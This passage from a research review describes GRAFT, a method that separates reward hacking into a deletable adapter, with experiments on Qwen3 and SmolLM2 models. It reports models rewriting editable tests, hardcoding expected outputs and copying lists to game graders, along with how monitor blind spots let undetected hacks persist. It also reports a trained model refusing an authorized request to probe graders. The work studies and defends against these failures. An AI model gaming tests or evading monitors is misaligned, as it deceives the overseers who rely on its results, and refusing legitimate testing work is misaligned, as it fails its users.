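Ward and colleagues use added neurons, which have their own input and output weights, because they found that LoRA adapters separated behaviours less well. A LoRA adapter adds a matrix to an existing weight matrix W. If two adapters could each add any matrix, the result would be W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and the gradients for Δ₁ and Δ₂ would be identical. Every unflagged rollout would then change both adapters in the same way. They suspect that a weaker version of this effect explains the poorer separation with LoRA.

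If the honest success in the table were really a hack that the monitor had missed, it would still contribute +1.33 to the retain adapter, almost as much as the +1.41 it would get with filtering. GRAFT therefore does not directly protect against undetected hacks. It can work only if such hacks become rare, or if each one changes the retain adapter less than expected from its advantage.

### Arithmetic puzzles with an editable test

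Ward and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic puzzles from Khalifa and colleagues. Each puzzle has two short program files. One might contain the numbers 44, 19 and 35, the target 98, and a blank for an expression. An honest model would fill in 44 + 19 + 35. The other file tests whether the expression uses each number once and equals the target. The model can edit both files. A separate score, which the developers use only for evaluation, compares the expression with the original puzzle.

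Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on contaminated solutions collected by Khalifa and colleagues, so that it would try hacks more consistently. After this, the model hacked on 4.7% of puzzles. During reinforcement learning, the monitor detected only tests rewritten to accept anything. They used LeetCode programming problems as the anchor environment.

A penalty based on this monitor had left undetected hacks in about 26% of rollouts. With GRAFT, the full model rewrote the test in up to 38% of rollouts, but deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%. The model also became better at solving a version of the puzzles that doesn't allow hacks. Ward and colleagues report an improvement of roughly 16 percentage points, but their detailed results suggest 19, from 60.2% before training to 79.2% after.

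In one comparison, both adapters learned from every rollout. Deleting one of them left a model that solved about as many puzzles but still hacked about 22% of the time, so deleting half of the added parameters is not enough without routing. In the other, training only on the anchor problems did not teach hacking but improved puzzle solving only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the puzzles themselves.

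The forget adapter also learned something more general than the exploit it had practised. On a hackable version of LeetCode, the full model hacked 39.6% of the time, mostly by returning the expected answers to the visible tests, an exploit the puzzles don't allow. Deleting the forget adapter reduced this to 9.9%, slightly below the rate before reinforcement learning. But this generalization was limited. Ward and colleagues also tried five prompts that differed more from the puzzles. On four of them, the full model hacked about as often as it had before training, and deleting the adapter reduced task performance by 3 to 7 points.

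### Six toy environments

GRAFT also worked in the six toy environments, where filtering and penalties had left high rates of undetected hacking. After the forget adapter was deleted, SmolLM2-135M hacked less than with any other method and did better at the intended tasks than before training. With the adapter in place, the model used both detectable and undetectable hacks, so it had not learned to evade the monitor.

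The anchor rollouts in these experiments came from the same hackable tasks as the other rollouts, not from a separate anchor environment. They made up a fifth of all rollouts, and those the monitor flagged received a penalty. GRAFT was therefore partly a penalty method here, although the penalty had much less influence than when Ward and colleagues applied it to every rollout.

They also made the monitor miss some of the hacks it could normally detect. GRAFT often still reduced hacking considerably when the monitor flagged as few as one in ten of these hacks. At every detection rate, it led to less hacking than a penalty did, but often also to worse task performance.

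Which hacks the monitor misses can matter more than how many it misses. In the addition environment, the monitor normally detects only hacks that contain the word "indeed". When Ward and colleagues swapped which hacks were detectable, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. Before training, over 80% of the hacks in this environment were of the kind the monitor normally detects, so after the swap it would initially have missed most hacks, leaving the forget adapter few examples to learn from. The swap made little difference in two other environments, where Ward and colleagues note that a substantial share of hacks remained detectable.

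### Supervised training on agents' recorded attempts

Ward and colleagues then applied GRAFT to supervised fine-tuning of a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The data were recordings of stronger models working on programming tasks over many turns, and half of the recordings contained reward hacking. The researchers labelled a random fifth of these hacks, or 10% of all the data, and used them to update only the forget adapter. About 44% of the unlabelled recordings also contained hacks. A random 1% of the unlabelled recordings updated only the retain adapter, and the rest updated both adapters.

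They tested the models on 99 new tasks with exploitable graders. In one version of the test, the prompt told the model that it was an authorized tester who should look for ways to pass without doing the work. The table shows how often the models hacked:

| Model | Hacking when asked to hack |
|---|---|
| Before this training | About 30% |
| Perfect filtering, which removed every hack from the data | About 30% |
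| GRAFT | 0% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, then one deleted | About 80% |

GRAFT also matched perfect filtering on the share of tasks solved correctly. Perfect filtering prevents the data from teaching the model to hack, but it doesn't make the model hack less than it already did. GRAFT must have done more than keep the hacks out of the retain adapter. The forget adapter may have made honest solutions less likely during training, so the retain adapter had to raise their probability further to reproduce the honest recordings. That extra increase would remain after the forget adapter was removed. This would be the same effect as in the formula from Wichers and colleagues, where a trait ends up weaker than it started if the request elicits it too strongly.

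This result may not be desirable. Ward and colleagues point out that a model that won't hack when told to is failing to follow the user's instructions. The prompt described a legitimate job, finding weaknesses in a grader, but the model trained with GRAFT attempted honest solutions instead. Like a recontextualized model, it would be of little use for finding exploits in training environments.

When models were not asked to hack, GRAFT had no clear advantage. Hacking rates were below about 5% for every method except ordinary training on all the data and a filter that removed only the labelled hacks. One of the methods below 5%, which trained both adapters on all the data and then deleted one, solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run. Even for that single GRAFT model, zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

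### Training the removable adapter first

GRAFT trains its two adapters together, whereas Riché and colleagues first train the removable one, called the inoculation adapter, on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a new adapter on data that contain both wanted and unwanted traits. After training, they discard the inoculation adapter and keep the new one.

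The method works on the same principle as preventative steering, but uses a trained adapter instead of a fixed vector. It succeeded in the cipher experiment mentioned earlier, where inoculation prompting had failed. Riché and colleagues trained a model to answer in French written in the cipher, but wanted it to learn only the French. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, although this training included no unencoded French.

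In nine supervised experiments, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but taught less of the wanted trait than preventative steering or inoculation prompting did. Two other versions, which add gates that learn when to weaken the frozen adapter, preserved more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted traits less. On average, the three versions offered the best trade-offs, but the confidence intervals were wide. The basic version also left fewer and weaker backdoors than inoculation prompting did, while one of the gated versions left several.

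An inoculation adapter requires examples of the unwanted trait before the main training begins. These can come from unrelated texts, but a developer may have none for an exploit that no model has found yet. GRAFT can collect its examples during training, as long as the monitor detects some of them. None of these studies tested inoculation adapters in reinforcement learning, where an adapter that already causes hacking could reduce the number of honest attempts, as a strong steering vector can.

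Ward and colleagues tested an inoculation adapter in their experiment with Qwen3-32B, training it on the labelled hacks and then freezing it. GRAFT did better, but they ran each method only once, so this is weak evidence that training the two adapters together is preferable.

### Why deletion can remove undetected hacks

Undetected hacks update the retain adapter in GRAFT, so their disappearance after deletion needs an explanation. Ward and colleagues suggest three.

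One is that the model explores less. If it already earns high rewards from detected hacks, it gains little by switching to undetected ones, so they stay rare. This fits the puzzle experiment, where no undetected kind of hack became common during training. The argument depends mainly on undetected hacks being rare, because any that appear can still have a large effect. For example, in a group of 14 flagged hacks, one undetected hack and one failure, the undetected hack would have an advantage of +0.26 in ordinary GRPO but +2.07 in GRAFT, which leaves the flagged hacks out of the average.

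Reduced exploration can't explain all the results. In some of the toy environments, the full model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training, but deletion removed the behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are fixed, so exploration plays no part.

Another explanation is inoculation. If the forget adapter also makes undetected hacks likely, the full model has little left to learn from them, so the retain adapter's updates are small. Ward and colleagues take GRAFT's advantage over the frozen inoculation adapter as a sign that inoculation by a frozen adapter doesn't fully explain the result. But GRAFT's forget adapter also learned from the unlabelled hacks, so it may have supplied more of the unwanted behaviour than the frozen adapter could. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out inoculation as the full explanation.

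The remaining explanation is absorption, where an undetected hack mostly strengthens features that the forget adapter already has. Shilov and colleagues found some evidence for this in their bilingual model. Without any routing, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the removable parameters than English text. This difference was much weaker in the permanent parameters, so update size alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. Ward and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their toy environments but found no strong separation between the adapters. Absorption is therefore better supported for pretraining than for GRAFT.

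Inoculation and absorption both require the forget adapter to learn something that detected and undetected hacks have in common. If an undetected hack works quite differently from the detected ones, the retain adapter may learn it in full.

### Costs and failures

GRAFT often leaves a model worse at the intended task than a penalty does. Honest solutions update both adapters, so some of the skill they teach may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. A monitor that wrongly flags honest solutions would increase this loss, because everything those solutions teach would go into the forget adapter.

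The full model can also stop producing honest solutions altogether. Ward and colleagues caused this in the sorting environment, where the model can earn reward by copying a list instead of sorting it. Half of the prompts don't reward copying, and an instruction about the output format normally makes them easy to recognize. When they replaced that instruction with a subtler clue, the model copied lists on every prompt, so it never practised sorting. GRAFT couldn't correct this because it doesn't change the reward. A penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

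Anchor rollouts seem to matter more for some tasks than others. Leaving them out made no significant difference on the arithmetic puzzles, but in the toy environments it reduced task performance to nearly zero in two cases and below the starting level in a third. A developer may struggle to find an anchor environment without exploits, although the penalized anchors in the toy environments worked well. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks, where developers may be able to check for exploits.

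Stopping training too early could also leave hacking in place. In some of the toy environments, the rate of hacking without the forget adapter fell only after the total reward had stopped rising, so a developer would need to keep training past that point.

Ward and colleagues used only simple rules, not language model judges, as monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments. All the tasks in those experiments involved a single response, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. A separate experiment with Qwen3-32B involved many turns, but its monitor missed hacks at random, which is easier to handle than a monitor that always misses the same kind of hack.

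A developer with several monitors could combine GRAFT with penalties, using some monitors to set penalties and others to determine which adapter learns from a rollout. The developer might use the most reliable monitors for penalties, since a model is less likely to learn to evade them.

Ward and colleagues also mention concurrent work that tries to separate hacking without labelled rollouts, by using a steering vector to set the starting weights of two LoRA adapters. In a small test on the LeetCode loophole described earlier, deleting one adapter reduced hacking from 53% to about 20%. But with the vector reversed, the model hacked 22% of the time after the deletion, so the vector may have contributed little.
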